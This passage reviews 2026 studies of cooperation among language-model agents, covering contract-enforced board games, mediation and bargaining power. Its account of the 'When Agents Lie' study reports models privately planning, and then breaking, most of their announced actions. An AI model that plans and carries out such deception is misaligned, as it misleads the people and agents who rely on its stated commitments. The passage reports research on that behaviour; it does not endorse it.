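For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Competition drove out the few models that still cooperated without an arrangement, while under contracts, mediation or repetition it drove out those that used the arrangement badly. The oldest model, GPT-4o, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so was in its interest. Each arrangement allows full cooperation in theory, so the differences come from how well the models used them.

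*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them older, on a board game in which each model played a copy of itself. The players crossed a grid of coloured squares by paying chips of the matching colour, and often needed chips that only the other player had. They could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but when the time came, they failed to pay 32% of the time, either by choice or because they had run out of chips.

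Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract, which a program enforced by transferring the chips. Across 80 boards, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games, compared with 61% without a contract.

When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each turn, that figure fell to 46%. These contracts covered about as many squares as the programmed ones, but the players made fewer additional trades afterwards. They often cited the contract when refusing a trade, even when it didn't cover all the squares they needed. Most of the models played each board only once per contract type, so the averages are more informative than any single model's results.

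Non-binding announcements are much less dependable. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models write a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six games. Where deception was most common, the models had already planned more than 90% of their broken announcements in private. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which led to gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth.

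The experiments with contracts didn't test what happens when one agent can bind itself first, because an agreement took effect only if every player accepted it. But bargaining power still mattered in another version of the board game, where players negotiated over how many of the 20 points for reaching the goal each would give the other. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of the contracts gave points to just one side. The stronger player did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, from which it gained an average of 7.4 points.
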